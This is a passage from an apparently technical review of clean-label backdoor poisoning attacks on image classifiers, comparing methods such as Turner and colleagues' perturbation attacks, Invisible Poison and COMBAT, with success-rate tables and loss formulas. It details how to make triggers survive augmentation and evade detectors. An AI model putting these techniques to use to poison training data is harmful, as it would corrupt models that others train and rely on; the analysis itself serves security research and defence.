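The released code also calculates success slightly differently from the formula in the paper. The "attack success rate" it prints is the share of images that the trigger moves into the target class, out of all test images that the model places in another class without the trigger, whatever their true label. The formula instead selects images by their true label, and the code also prints that figure under another name. The two figures should be close for a model that classifies clean images well. They can differ more when the attacker has poisoned the entire target class, because the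 model then misclassifies clean images of that class and the printed "attack success rate" includes them.

### An attacker with a different model and dataset

An attacker who contributes images to a dataset may not know which network the victim will train. Turner and colleagues tested this case with a surrogate that differed from the victim's model in both architecture and training data. The victim trained a ResNet, which has shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers, on CIFAR-10. The surrogate was a VGG-style network, an older design without shortcuts, adversarially trained on 50,000 random images from CINIC-10. They chose this pair because adversarial examples tend to transfer relatively poorly between the two designs.

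The attack became weaker but still clearly beat the ordinary patch on correctly labelled images. An exact match between surrogate and victim therefore helps but is not essential. Without this result, we could infer little from the main experiment about attackers outside a laboratory.

The attacker in this test was still fairly well informed, because the surrogate learned the same ten classes as the victim's model, from as many labelled images. The test does not cover an attacker who knows only the target class or must guess the others. It also changes the architecture and the training data together, so it cannot show how much each contributes to any drop in the attack's success. Turner and colleagues call their main attack "white-box", which usually means the attacker has full access to a model, but here the attacker sees the surrogate's parameters, not the victim's.

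Other work also suggests that attacks are less effective when the attacker's model doesn't match the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at test time. Its accuracy was 46% when the attacker could compute gradients on the model itself, and above 64% when the attacker was limited to weaker attacks, such as those transferred from another network. A mismatch may matter less for a poisoning attack, since its images only have to be harder to learn and don't each have to cause a particular mistake.

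### Cropping and flipping

Many victims would routinely use data augmentation. Turner and colleagues used random left-right flips, random crops of 2 pixels and a rescaling of each image's pixel values, which together raised accuracy on clean images from 87% to 92%. The attacker has to add the trigger before the victim augments the images.

A flip moves a square in the bottom right corner to the bottom left, and a crop can cut part of it off. Suppose each crop shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels, up to two in either direction, both horizontally and vertically, with all 25 combinations equally likely. The square then stays whole in 9 of the 25 cases, or 36%. The victim's model still trains on a good number of complete squares, but their positions vary and many other squares are damaged, whereas the attacker's test images always have a complete square in the same corner.

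The remedy was to put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a left-right flip leaves the arrangement unchanged. Any small shift that cuts into one corner leaves the opposite corner intact. Turner and colleagues compared the two triggers on the frog class, using a fainter version of the pattern that shifts pixel values by 32 instead of replacing them with black and white:

| Trigger | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
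|---|---|---|
| One corner | About the same as four corners | Much lower at every poisoning rate |
| Four corners | About the same as one corner | Above 80% with 300 or more poisoned images |

Without augmentation, the extra squares made little difference, so the improvement with augmentation must come mainly from keeping at least one square intact rather than from covering four times as many pixels. When Turner and colleagues repeated the test with augmentation on all ten classes, the one-corner trigger had a success rate near zero on almost every class, while the four-corner trigger worked on most of them.

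The fall to nearly zero with augmentation seriously limits the result with 75 images, which used one corner and no augmentation. Random flips and crops are part of normal training, not a defence, so a victim could defeat the one-corner attack without suspecting it. An attacker who expects augmentation can easily avoid this by using four corners, and may even benefit, because augmentation raised the success rate of the four-corner attack. Turner and colleagues suggest that having to classify altered copies of every picture as well makes the model's task harder, so it relies more on the trigger, but they did not test this explanation separately.

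## How the GAN, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ variants compare without a defence

Turner and colleagues found that pixel perturbations generally worked better than GAN interpolation. The GAN attack usually beat a plain patch on correctly labelled images, but by less than the perturbations did. Jin and colleagues later trained new models on the altered images that Turner and colleagues had released. They were testing a filter that removes poisoned images, but they also measured how often each attack succeeded without it. Those unfiltered results can be compared fairly directly because Jin and colleagues trained the same network in the same way on all three variants.

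### Retraining on the released images

Jin and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They attacked five of the ten classes and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the target class (250, 500 or 1,000 images). The trigger was a 3 × 3 checkerboard in each corner of the image.

The table gives the percentage of test images that the trigger moved from a correct label to the target class. Each figure is the median of three runs with different random seeds, and the last row averages the five classes.

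| Target class | GAN 5% | GAN 10% | GAN 20% | ℓ2 5% | ℓ2 10% | ℓ2 20% | ℓ∞ 5% | ℓ∞ 10% | ℓ∞ 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 45.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Bird | 1.3 | 12.1 | 27.2 | 30.1 | 68.9 | 76.4 | 13.7 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Deer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 57.4 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 4.1 |
| Horse | 0.5 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 1.0 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
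| Truck | 0.3 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 68.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 33.4 | 66.6 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 38.0 |

A model trained only on clean images scores 0.0% or 0.1% on this measure, so 250 GAN images have almost no effect. The ℓ2 attack beat the GAN attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons and lost the other, at the lowest dose, by 0.2 points. On average, 500 ℓ2 images did much better than 1,000 GAN images.

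The gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is less consistent. At 20%, the ℓ2 mean is nearly 29 points higher, but almost all of that difference comes from the deer and truck classes. On the other three classes, the two attacks average 63% and 62%.

None of these rates is near 100%, although other researchers have reported 96% for the same attack. The stricter measure accounts for only a little of the shortfall. These models misclassify about 7% of clean test images, so the usual formula could raise each rate by up to about 7 points, bringing the best result to at most 83%.

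With Jin and colleagues' filter, the attack success rate was below 1% in 41 of the 45 cases, though 13 of those were already below 1% without it. In the other four, it ranged from 1.1% to 20.3%.

A dirty-label attack was also tested on two of the same target classes, with the same total numbers of poisoned images. With horse as the target, relabelled images gave success rates of 76.2%, 83.3% and 89.1% at the three doses, far above the ℓ2 attack at the two lower doses. The same network and training can therefore produce a strong backdoor. But with bird as the target, relabelled images gave only 0.1%, 0.8% and 74.2%, which is worse than the ℓ2 attack at every dose. The trigger is a likely reason, because the dirty-label images carried one small pattern in a random place, sometimes a single pixel, whereas the clean-label images carried four checkerboards.

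### Which perturbation budget?

Jin and colleagues describe the images as strongly perturbed but don't give τ or ε. The most likely settings are τ = 0.2 and an ℓ2 limit of 300, since Turner and colleagues chose both for their main tests. Of the image files they released, the default configuration uses "two_300", which holds images with an ℓ2 limit of 300. There is no similar default for ℓ∞.

This makes it hard to say whether the ℓ2 norm itself is better for an attacker. If the ℓ2 limit was 300, every ℓ∞ limit in the original tests allowed a larger total change to the picture, yet the ℓ∞ attack still did worse on most classes at 20%. If the ℓ2 limit was 600, the ℓ2 attack may have done better because it was allowed a larger total change. The GAN comparison has a similar problem, because τ has no equivalent in pixels. The results compare three particular sets of images and don't show the best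 that each method can do.

### Lower rates than in the original tests

With an ℓ2 limit of 300 and 75 poisoned images, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on five of the ten classes. Jin and colleagues used more than three times as many poisoned images at their lowest dose, but their best ℓ2 success rate at that dose was 30.1%. Both groups used images from the same release, so the difference probably comes from the training, the trigger or the choice of ε.

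Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps of 50 images each, which is 100 passes through the 50,000 training images. Jin and colleagues also made 100 passes, but they used a different network, an initial step size of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and a stronger penalty on large parameters. Their accuracy of about 93% on clean images suggests that they also used data augmentation, which Turner and colleagues did not use in their main test. But augmentation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because it made the four-corner trigger more effective in Turner and colleagues' tests.

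Training settings can greatly affect an attack's success rate, as Jin and colleagues found when they tested another attack, Sleeper Agent. It makes ℓ∞-limited changes to correctly labelled images and leaves the trigger out of the training set. They generated 24 poisoned datasets with the attack's original code and trained a ResNet-32 on each. The average success rate was 49.1% with the attack's original training settings. With Jin and colleagues' own settings and the same architecture, it was 4.5%, hardly more than the 3.0% for a model trained without the poison. Accuracy on clean images was between 89% and 90% with both settings.

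That drop happened without any filter or repair. A victim who trains with ordinary but different settings can escape an attack by luck, so an undefended success rate depends on the training setup as well as the attack. Sleeper Agent may be unusually fragile because its perturbations have to steer training in a particular direction, whereas the other attacks show the model the trigger directly. Still, the rates in the table may not carry over to another training setup.

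### Differences between classes

Target class matters about as much as method. At a 10% dose, the ℓ2 attack's success rate ranges from 6.1% on airplane to 68.9% on bird. Bird is also the best target for the GAN attack at every dose, and airplane is the worst.

One possible reason is that some classes are already harder to recognise, so the same perturbation leaves the model less to use. Jin and colleagues give overall accuracy for these runs, not accuracy by class, so their results can't confirm this.

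Success also rises abruptly with the number of poisoned images. Doubling the ℓ2 images from 500 to 1,000 raises the truck class's success rate from 12.5% to 68.6%. This suggests that the model learns the backdoor fairly suddenly once there are enough poisoned images. Near that point, small differences between training runs could decide whether the attack succeeds. The table reports the median of three runs, so it shows a failure when two fail and one succeeds.

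In two cases, both with the ℓ∞ attack, the success rate fell when the amount of poison doubled. It dropped from 14.4% to 4.1% on deer and from 3.7% to 1.0% on truck. With 9,000 test images outside the target class, the drop on deer is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but random variation in training could explain both drops.

The model may also have learned to recognise the perturbed images themselves from a thousand examples, and so relied less on the trigger, but chance seems at least as likely to explain the fall. The ℓ2 attack shows no such fall on the same two classes. The success rate also fell much further in the dirty-label runs, where the attacker doesn't perturb the images. Relabelling trucks as birds worked 83.0% of the time at 10% poisoning and 41.2% at 20%.

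### Why a blurred image may teach the trigger weakly

GAN interpolation and pixel perturbations both make images harder to classify, so it isn't obvious why one works so much better. Turner and colleagues point out that the trigger appears at test time on a clear photograph of something else, so the model has to both detect the trigger and give it more weight than the rest of the photograph.

They suggest that interpolated images look smoothed out and lack strong features of any class, so a weak association between the trigger and the label is enough to classify them correctly in training. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, some visible and some not, so the model can get the label right only if the trigger outweighs them.

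A toy model with two labels, bird and frog, and invented numbers shows the difference. It adds up a score s and gives "bird" the probability 1 / (1 + e^−s), so bird is more likely than frog when s is positive.

| | Trained on blurred birds | Trained on perturbed birds |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the training picture without the trigger | 0 | −4 |
| Trigger score needed for a 95% probability of "bird" | 3 | 7 |
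| Score of a clear frog photograph | −5 | −5 |
| Score of that photograph with the trigger | −2 | 2 |
| Probability of "bird" | 12% | 88% |

Both models classify their own training images equally well. An image has little further effect on the parameters once the model gives its label a probability of 95%, so training on blurred birds does little to raise the trigger's score above 3. A score of 3 is too low to make the model classify a real frog with the trigger as a bird.

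This account fits the weak results of GAN images below τ = 0.2, which were already blurry but contained little of another class.

Turner and colleagues also trained models on GAN images with a faint trigger, and the attack succeeded far more often when they tested with a fully visible one. The models had evidently learned the pattern, but not strongly enough for the faint version to outweigh the other evidence in the image. This result supports the idea of competing evidence, but it doesn't explain why the GAN attack is weaker, because the ℓ2 attack improved in the same way.

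Pixel blending is harder to explain, because it adds visible features from a second picture without much blurring, yet it generally did worse than GAN interpolation. Perhaps a bird blended at 80% strength is still so easy to recognise that the model can classify it without the trigger.

### Adding noise

Turner and colleagues tested their explanation with random noise. They added noise with a mean of zero to every pixel value in images of dogs, then added the trigger. They repeatedly doubled the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 256 and compared the results with those from images without added noise.

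A little noise made the attack somewhat more effective, but a lot of noise made it much less effective. With a standard deviation of 256, the noise is larger than the range of pixel values, so hardly any of the dog remains. If harder-to-learn images always produced a stronger backdoor, these should have produced the strongest, so the result rules out this simplest version of the hard-to-learn principle.

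The effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. Noise with a standard deviation of about 5.4 has an ℓ2 norm of about 300, the same as the main pixel attack's budget. Random noise of that size mostly leaves the dog recognisable, while projected gradient descent uses the same budget for the changes that raise the loss most.

The experiment doesn't single out the explanation, because every noisy picture in the training set is labelled "dog", so a model can classify these pictures by their heavy noise and ignore the square. The same could be true of GAN images, which all have the target label and share a blurry look that other training images lack. The attack would then be weak because the model has a second shortcut, not because a weak trigger is enough.

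### Removing the trigger from the training images

Measuring the loss on the poisoned images without their triggers could distinguish between these possibilities. Turner and colleagues measured a high loss without the trigger for the ℓ2 attack, which rules out the perturbation itself as a second shortcut.

They didn't run the same test on GAN images, where the two accounts predict different results. If GAN images contain no strong features of any class, a model without the trigger should spread its probability evenly across the ten classes, giving the correct class 10% and a loss of 2.3. If the model recognises the GAN's blurry look, the loss should be close to zero. An adversarial image that resembles a wrong class should have a higher loss than an even spread would give. For example, if the correct class gets a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6.

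To run this test, a researcher would only need to select a GAN file instead of an ℓ2 one, because Turner and colleagues' code already saves a copy of each poisoned training set without triggers and records the loss on it.

Jin and colleagues also trained models on an eighth of the clean data and added more and more poisoned images to the target class. For all three variants, accuracy on clean images of the target class rose, while accuracy on the other classes fell. They attribute this to the perturbations, which make the target class look more like the other classes, so the model starts to mistake images from those classes for the target class.

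If that is right, the GAN images contain features of wrong classes, which is some evidence that they are not merely blurred. But the added images also made the target class larger than the others, and that alone would make a model choose it more often. Adding the same number of clean images to the class would have shown how much of the effect comes from class size.

The blurring explanation is plausible and fits the results in the table, but the direct evidence for it comes from noisy images and ℓ2 images rather than the GAN images it is meant to explain.

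### Choosing hard images instead of making them

An attacker who selects naturally difficult photographs adds no blur or perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues, whose method selects images unlike their neighbours, tested this at several doses with airplane as the target class. The table gives success rates for a plain patch.

| Victim's network | Images chosen | 5% of class | 10% of class | 20% of class |
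|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random | 30.81% | 45.01% | 78.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Hard | 90.01% | 92.14% | 99.26% |
| VGG-19 | Random | 63.24% | 78.39% | 79.55% |
| VGG-19 | Hard | 83.43% | 89.61% | 87.70% |

On ResNet-18, 250 hard images did better than 1,000 random ones. The advantage was smaller on VGG-19, where random images already worked well, and going from 500 to 1,000 hard images slightly lowered the success rate.

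They also included easy images in a test of Zeng and colleagues' trigger. With 25 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 13.06% of the time when those images were easy, 56.16% when they were random and 89.65% when they were hard. But on a dataset of sketches, selection raised the plain patch's success rate only from 0.79% to 2.38%.

These results support the general principle that models learn the trigger from hard images, but they do much less to explain why GAN images do worse than perturbed ones. A photograph can be hard to classify because it shows very little, like a distant bird in fog, or because it resembles something else, like an airplane shaped like a bird. If the blurring explanation is right, the second kind should make better poison, but the selection method doesn't distinguish between them.

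There is one weak hint in its favour. For an earlier test, Nguyen and colleagues ranked images by the ℓ2 distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With ten classes, an image scores about 0.95 if the model gives every class equal probability, and about 1.41 if the model confidently picks a wrong class. The top of the ranking therefore favours images with features of a wrong class. Success kept rising up to the hardest tenth of the class, without the drop seen with heavy noise. The hint is weak because that tenth could easily contain both sorts of image.

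These results don't show that choosing hard images works better than making them, because Nguyen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used different triggers, training settings and success measures. With 500 poisoned airplanes, a patch on random, otherwise unaltered photographs succeeded 45.01% of the time for Nguyen and colleagues, while the ℓ2 attack succeeded 6.1% of the time for Jin and colleagues. The perturbation can hardly have made the images easier to classify, so the differences in setup evidently outweigh its effect.

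A fair comparison would train one network on both kinds of image, and on hard images that the attacker has also perturbed. Nguyen and colleagues leave that combination to future work. Turner and colleagues' code has an option to poison the images with the lowest confidence first, but the script that builds their poisoned datasets picks images at random instead.

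## Autoencoders that write triggers into correctly labelled images

Some attackers train an autoencoder to output perturbations that serve as the trigger. They add a perturbation to some target-class images before the victim trains the model, and later to any photograph they want the model to misclassify. In some designs the perturbation differs from one image to the next. The attacks of Turner and colleagues also perturb training images, but only to make them harder to learn, and use a separate square in the corner as the trigger.

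### One pass instead of a hundred steps

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the basic method for ordinary adversarial examples, without poisoning any data. They put an image x into a network g, which outputs a change for every pixel value. They scale these changes to fit the perturbation budget, add them to the image, and clip the result so that every pixel value stays valid. The altered image then goes into a classifier f that is already trained. If the attacker wants f to output the label t, training in essence looks for

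min over the parameters of g of E[ L(f(x + g(x)), t) ], subject to ‖g(x)‖ ≤ ε

Projected gradient descent changes the pixels of one image, so every new image needs its own search. Here the gradient passes back through the classifier and updates only the parameters of g, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The same g is used for all images. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier, and one pass through g produces a perturbation for a new image within milliseconds.

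There are several ways to enforce an ℓ∞ limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the network outputs changes of (8, −20, 4) to three pixel values. Clipping gives (8, −10, 4). Poursaeed and colleagues instead multiply all three by 10/20, which gives (4, −10, 2). This keeps the proportions of the pattern but shrinks changes that were already within the limit. Another option is to end the network with tanh, or another function whose output lies between −1 and 1, and multiply that output by the limit.

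A trained network processes each image quickly, but training it can take a long time. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed several attacks on one graphics card, including the time to train any surrogate or generator. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Turner and colleagues' image-by-image attack and COMBAT, a generator attack described below, each took at least 100,000 seconds (more than a day). A generator therefore doesn't necessarily make it faster to poison a fixed set of images. Its speed per image matters more once the victim's model is in use, when the attacker may need a different trigger for every photograph.

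The three backdoor attacks below all use a U-Net, an autoencoder with direct links between matching layers of the encoder and decoder. These links carry fine detail that would otherwise be lost when the encoder compresses the image to a short code.

### Invisible Poison

*Invisible Poison* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an autoencoder to convert an ordinary, visible trigger picture into noise. The autoencoder takes only the trigger picture as input, so every poisoned image gets the same noise.

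To train the autoencoder A, they use the first five layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. These layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and training minimises

E[ | μφ(A(x)) − φ(x) | ], with μ = 0.35

The loss is zero when the noise produces the same features as the picture at 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times the strength. Stronger features require higher pixel values, which cannot exceed 255. Once some pixels reach that cap, training raises others, and after enough rounds the picture looks like heavy noise.

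Ning and colleagues converted ordinary ImageNet photographs in this way, and a trained ResNet-18 classified 67.76% of them correctly, compared with 69.76% of the originals. The noise therefore seems to preserve nearly everything the network uses. But this depends on batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread across a batch of images. Every image in the test batches was noise, whereas in a victim's training run perhaps one image per batch carries the noise. When the researchers put a single converted trigger in a batch of 128 and had another autoencoder reconstruct the picture, the result was blurred and deformed.

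The victim's model therefore doesn't learn the original trigger, so the attacker has to use the noise as the trigger at test time too. In tests of attacks through a camera, the visible picture activated the backdoor at most 9.3% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

To poison a photograph x, the attacker averages it with the noise n:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5n

Ning and colleagues consider the result almost identical to the original to a human eye, but the method has no norm limit. Averaging can move a pixel value by up to 127.5, compared with at most 51 for the pixel blending of Turner and colleagues. Yu and colleagues measured a success rate of 73% on CIFAR-10 instead of 98% when the perturbation was capped at 16/255.

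Without a cap, the attack works with few poisoned images. The table gives success rates on ResNet-18 models trained from scratch. ImageNet10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes with 500 training images each.

| Poisoning rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| 1% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| 2% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 99.1% |

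On ImageNet10, a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 25 images, or 5% of the target class. In another ImageNet10 experiment, the same number of poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 94.3%. Ning and colleagues also attacked a model that separates advertisements from other pictures, and 10 poisoned images gave a success rate of 96.4%. The stated poisoning rate of 0.5% must be a share of one class in that experiment, because the training set had about 1,900 images in each of its two classes.

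At the highest poisoning rate tested on ImageNet10, the 500 poisoned images made up the whole target class, yet accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.5 points. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class with their own attacks, the model misclassified every clean image of that class. A photograph mixed at half strength presumably still contains enough detail for the model to learn the class.

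The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Attacks using noise made with ResNet-18's early layers succeeded at least 98.1% of the time on five other architectures, with 2% of the data poisoned. Early layers detect simple features such as short lines and curves, which most image classifiers use. The VGG-16 results on ImageNet10 are a reason for caution, though, because the reported success rates match those for ResNet-18 to three digits at all three doses, which would be unusual for separate training runs.

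When Ning and colleagues photographed a screen showing an image with the noise added, the attack succeeded less than 9% of the time. They therefore used a Wasserstein GAN to train another generator, which makes a bolder pattern that affects the network similarly and still works when printed. With 1% of the data poisoned, a printed pattern covering about 1% of the picture activated the backdoor 80.2% of the time.

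### A different trigger for each image

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, put the photograph itself into the U-Net, which outputs a perturbation Δ(x) made for that photograph. They train the U-Net to do different things to different classes. On target-class images, the perturbation should make the correct label hard to recognise, as in the attacks of Turner and colleagues. On all other images, it should make the classifier output the target class. The loss is

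L_total = αL_t + βL_nt + γL_LPIPS

L_t = sum over target-class images of H(f(x + Δ(x)), y_low)

L_nt = sum over other images of H(f(x + Δ(x)), t)

L_LPIPS = sum over all images of LPIPS(x, x + Δ(x))

with ‖Δ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε throughout. Here f is a classifier that the attacker already has, t is the target class, and y_low is the label that f considers least likely for the unaltered image. H is the cross-entropy, which is small when f gives a high probability to the stated label. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. The weights are α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 10.

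In the experiments the target class is "gas pump". The U-Net lowers its loss by pushing f's prediction towards the least likely label when a photograph shows a gas pump, and towards "gas pump" when it shows another class, such as a parachute. Luo and colleagues trained the U-Net on 931 images of gas pumps and 103 images from each of the other nine classes, so that it would learn both tasks at about the same speed.

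Luo and colleagues tested the attack on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with about 1,000 training images each. They poisoned 5% of the training set, or about 500 images, which is roughly half of the gas pump images. The victim fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the data for one pass. With the perturbation limited to 30/255, the attack succeeded 98.98% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 97.98%, compared with 98.32% for a model trained on clean data.

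The penalty on visible differences did not keep the perturbation small. Luo and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.53 decibels for these images, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 27 levels, close to the limit of 30.

Because the trigger covers the whole picture, cropping cannot remove it. With random rotations, crops and flips during training, the success rate at a limit of 25/255 fell from 95.49% to 93.35%. Luo and colleagues also tested a version of Turner and colleagues' attack that used a one-step perturbation and a large square. Its success rate was 15.03% without augmentation. A single pass over the data may not be enough for a model to learn the square.

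That short training also favours Luo and colleagues' attack. The attacker trains the U-Net to fool f, and the victim starts from the same f and changes it only a little. A perturbation that already fools f will probably still fool it after one pass of fine-tuning, even if the data contain no poison.

### Separating an adversarial effect from a backdoor

A high attack success rate does not prove that the poisoned data created a backdoor, because the trigger may be an adversarial example that would fool any similar model. In that case, the attack would work without poisoning, and removing the poisoned images would not stop it.

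Applying the same triggers to a model trained without poison distinguishes the two effects. Luo and colleagues did this at five limits. The table gives their success rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| ℓ∞ limit | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference | Share of the remaining images gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 23.49% | 36.10% | 12.61 points | 16% |
| 15/255 | 41.57% | 85.47% | 43.90 points | 75% |
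| 20/255 | 42.90% | 89.28% | 46.38 points | 81% |
| 25/255 | 45.65% | 95.49% | 49.84 points | 92% |
| 30/255 | 41.40% | 98.98% | 57.58 points | 98% |

If a is the success rate on the clean model and b the rate on the backdoored one, the last column is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

This is the share of images that fooled the backdoored model but not the clean one, assuming every image that fooled the clean model also fooled the backdoored one. The simple difference understates strong attacks, because poisoning cannot add successes among images that the trigger already moves to the target class.

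At 10/255, about two-thirds of the successes would have happened without poisoning. At 30/255, poisoning accounts for more than half of the total and for nearly every image whose label the perturbation alone could not change. The 98.98% success rate is therefore partly an adversarial effect, though poisoning contributes a great deal. Luo and colleagues intended both effects and present the success on clean models as an advantage. It does help an attacker who only wants wrong labels, but it makes the 98.98% a poor measure of what the poisoned data did.

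It is less clear what the model learned from the poison. The poisoned training images are gas pumps with perturbations that hide their usual features. At test time, perturbations are added to parachutes to make them look like gas pumps to a classifier. The same U-Net makes both sets of perturbations, so they may share a texture that the model learned to associate with the label. The model may also have become more likely to label any heavily perturbed image "gas pump". Testing it with unrelated noise of the same strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

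The way Luo and colleagues count images may also affect the comparison. They report a "fooling rate", which Poursaeed and colleagues use to mean the share of images whose predicted label changes. On the backdoored model at 30/255, it is 87.56%, lower than the success rate. That would be nearly impossible if both rates covered only images from outside the target class, because moving an image to the target class changes its predicted label. The success rate may therefore include images of gas pumps, the target class, in which case a trigger that does nothing could score around 10%.

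For Invisible Poison, a short calculation can replace the test on a clean model. The attack's autoencoder never uses the target class, so a triggered image is the same whichever class is the target, and a clean model gives it only one label. Averaged over all ten possible targets, a clean model can therefore put at most one in nine triggered images from other classes, or about 11%, in the target class. Ning and colleagues repeated their main ImageNet10 experiment with ten randomly chosen targets and reported rates above 94%, which must come almost entirely from a backdoor.

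Yang and colleagues tested their own attack on clean models. Its trigger is a fixed checkerboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 5.20% of the time on clean models and 95.72% of the time on models trained with 20 poisoned images. The trigger therefore has hardly any adversarial effect on its own, and nearly all of the attack's success depends on the poison.

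### COMBAT

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, found that a generator trained only to produce the target class tends to learn adversarial noise. They prevent this by adding a penalty when its trigger fools a clean model. For each image x with correct label y, the generator minimises

L(f(G(x)), t) + λ₁‖δ(x)‖₂ + λ₂L(h(G(x)), y)

where δ(x) is the noise, G(x) the image with the trigger, f a surrogate that trains on poisoned data, and h a separate classifier that trained on clean data and no longer changes. The first term makes the surrogate output the target class t, the second keeps the noise small, and the third keeps the clean classifier's answer correct. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.02 and 0.8.

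If the surrogate f were also a fixed clean model, the first and third terms would conflict, since two similar models would have to give the same image different labels. The surrogate therefore has to learn the backdoor from triggers, but the generator that makes those triggers has to be trained against a backdoored surrogate.

Huynh and colleagues solve this by training the generator and the surrogate in turn. They take a small batch of images, add the generator's current triggers to some of the target-class images, and update the surrogate on the mixture, as a victim would. Then they update the generator to make its triggers work better on that surrogate, and repeat with the next batch. Both updates strengthen the link between trigger and target class, unlike in a GAN, where the networks work against each other. In tests on CIFAR-10, this gave higher success rates than training the generator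 against a fixed clean surrogate.

To measure the third term's effect, they trained victim models with and without poisoned data and applied the same triggers to both. They made the triggers with a PreActResNet-18 surrogate.

| Victim's model | Third term | Success on unpoisoned model | Success on poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | No | 91.29% | 94.72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Yes | 6.60% | 97.73% |
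| MobileNetV2 | No | 92.54% | 93.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 13.66% | 98.70% |
| VGG13 | No | 79.81% | 93.17% |
| VGG13 | Yes | 4.61% | 97.10% |

Without the third term, poisoning half of the target class added 3.4 points to the success rate on PreActResNet-18 and 1.4 on MobileNetV2. The triggers worked almost as well on models trained without poison, so testing only the poisoned models would have wrongly suggested a strong backdoor attack. With the term, nearly all of the success depends on the poisoned data, even on architectures other than that of h, although some adversarial effect remains, especially on MobileNetV2.

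This table gives the clearest evidence in any of these works that a generator's triggers plant a backdoor. Success on poisoned models rose in all three cases, so an attacker can avoid adversarial noise without lowering the success rate.

### COMBAT's success rates and its budget

In the main test on CIFAR-10, Huynh and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and limited the noise to 10/255. The 97.73% in the table comes from this test. With the same poisoning rate and noise limit, the attack succeeded 83.78% of the time on ten ImageNet classes and 99.84% on CelebA, a set of face photographs that they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. In both of these tests, the victim trained a ResNet-18.

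Tightening the perturbation limit to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate to 83.20%. With only 25 poisoned images and a looser limit of 16/255, the rate was 72.31%. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 6.08% with 20 images at 10/255, so the attack can fail when both the number of poisoned images and the limit are low.

The stated limit does not cover everything the attack does to an image. To avoid detectors that look for fine-grained noise, Huynh and colleagues remove the high frequencies from the generator's output, keeping the lowest 65% in each direction. They then add the noise and blur the whole picture slightly:

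G(x) = blur(x + η · filter(g(x)))

Here g outputs values between −1 and 1, and η is the limit on the noise. The blur is applied last, so it changes the photograph as well as the noise. This makes little difference in smooth areas, but at sharp edges the change can far exceed η. In the extreme case of a single white pixel on black, the strongest blur COMBAT uses would lower the pixel's value from 255 to about 52. COMBAT's limit of 10/255 therefore isn't equivalent to the same limit in an attack that keeps the finished image within 10/255 of the original. The blur could also become part of the trigger, since every poisoned image has it.

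The attack worked less consistently on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Its success rate against a small one was 87.10% on CIFAR-10 and 99.77% on CelebA, but only 23.11% on the ten ImageNet classes. Huynh and colleagues attribute the low rate to the size of the ImageNet training set, which has 13,000 images, compared with over 160,000 in CelebA. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in image size and in how varied the pictures are.

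The method can also plant a backdoor for every class at once. Huynh and colleagues give the generator the desired label as a second input, so it makes a different trigger for each label, and they poison some images in all ten classes of CIFAR-10 without changing their labels. The attacker can then choose, at the time of the attack, which wrong label the model gives. This version succeeded 99.07% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 92.48%. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) examines whether existing clean-label attacks also work on training sets that include generated images.

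### An autoencoder that plants no backdoor

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, also train an autoencoder to add bounded noise to correctly labelled training images, but they aim to make the victim's model fail on unaltered images. The autoencoder learns to add noise that raises the loss on clean images of a classifier trained on the noisy ones. When they altered all of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most about 8/255, accuracy on clean test images fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. The classifier had largely learned the noise instead of the pictures. When given only the noise made for each test image, it predicted the correct label 72.98% of the time. In another version, they trained the noise to make the classifier label each handwritten digit as the next one, which worked on 79.7% of clean test digits. Neither version is a backdoor, because the errors happen without a trigger,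 and a victim would notice them as soon as they tested the model on clean images.

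## Generators that write triggers into relabelled images

An attacker who can change labels doesn't have to make pictures hard to recognise for the model to learn the trigger. In a picture of a frog labelled "bird", everything except the trigger points to a different label. The model could memorise each of these pictures separately, but the trigger is a single cue that predicts the label "bird" for all of them.

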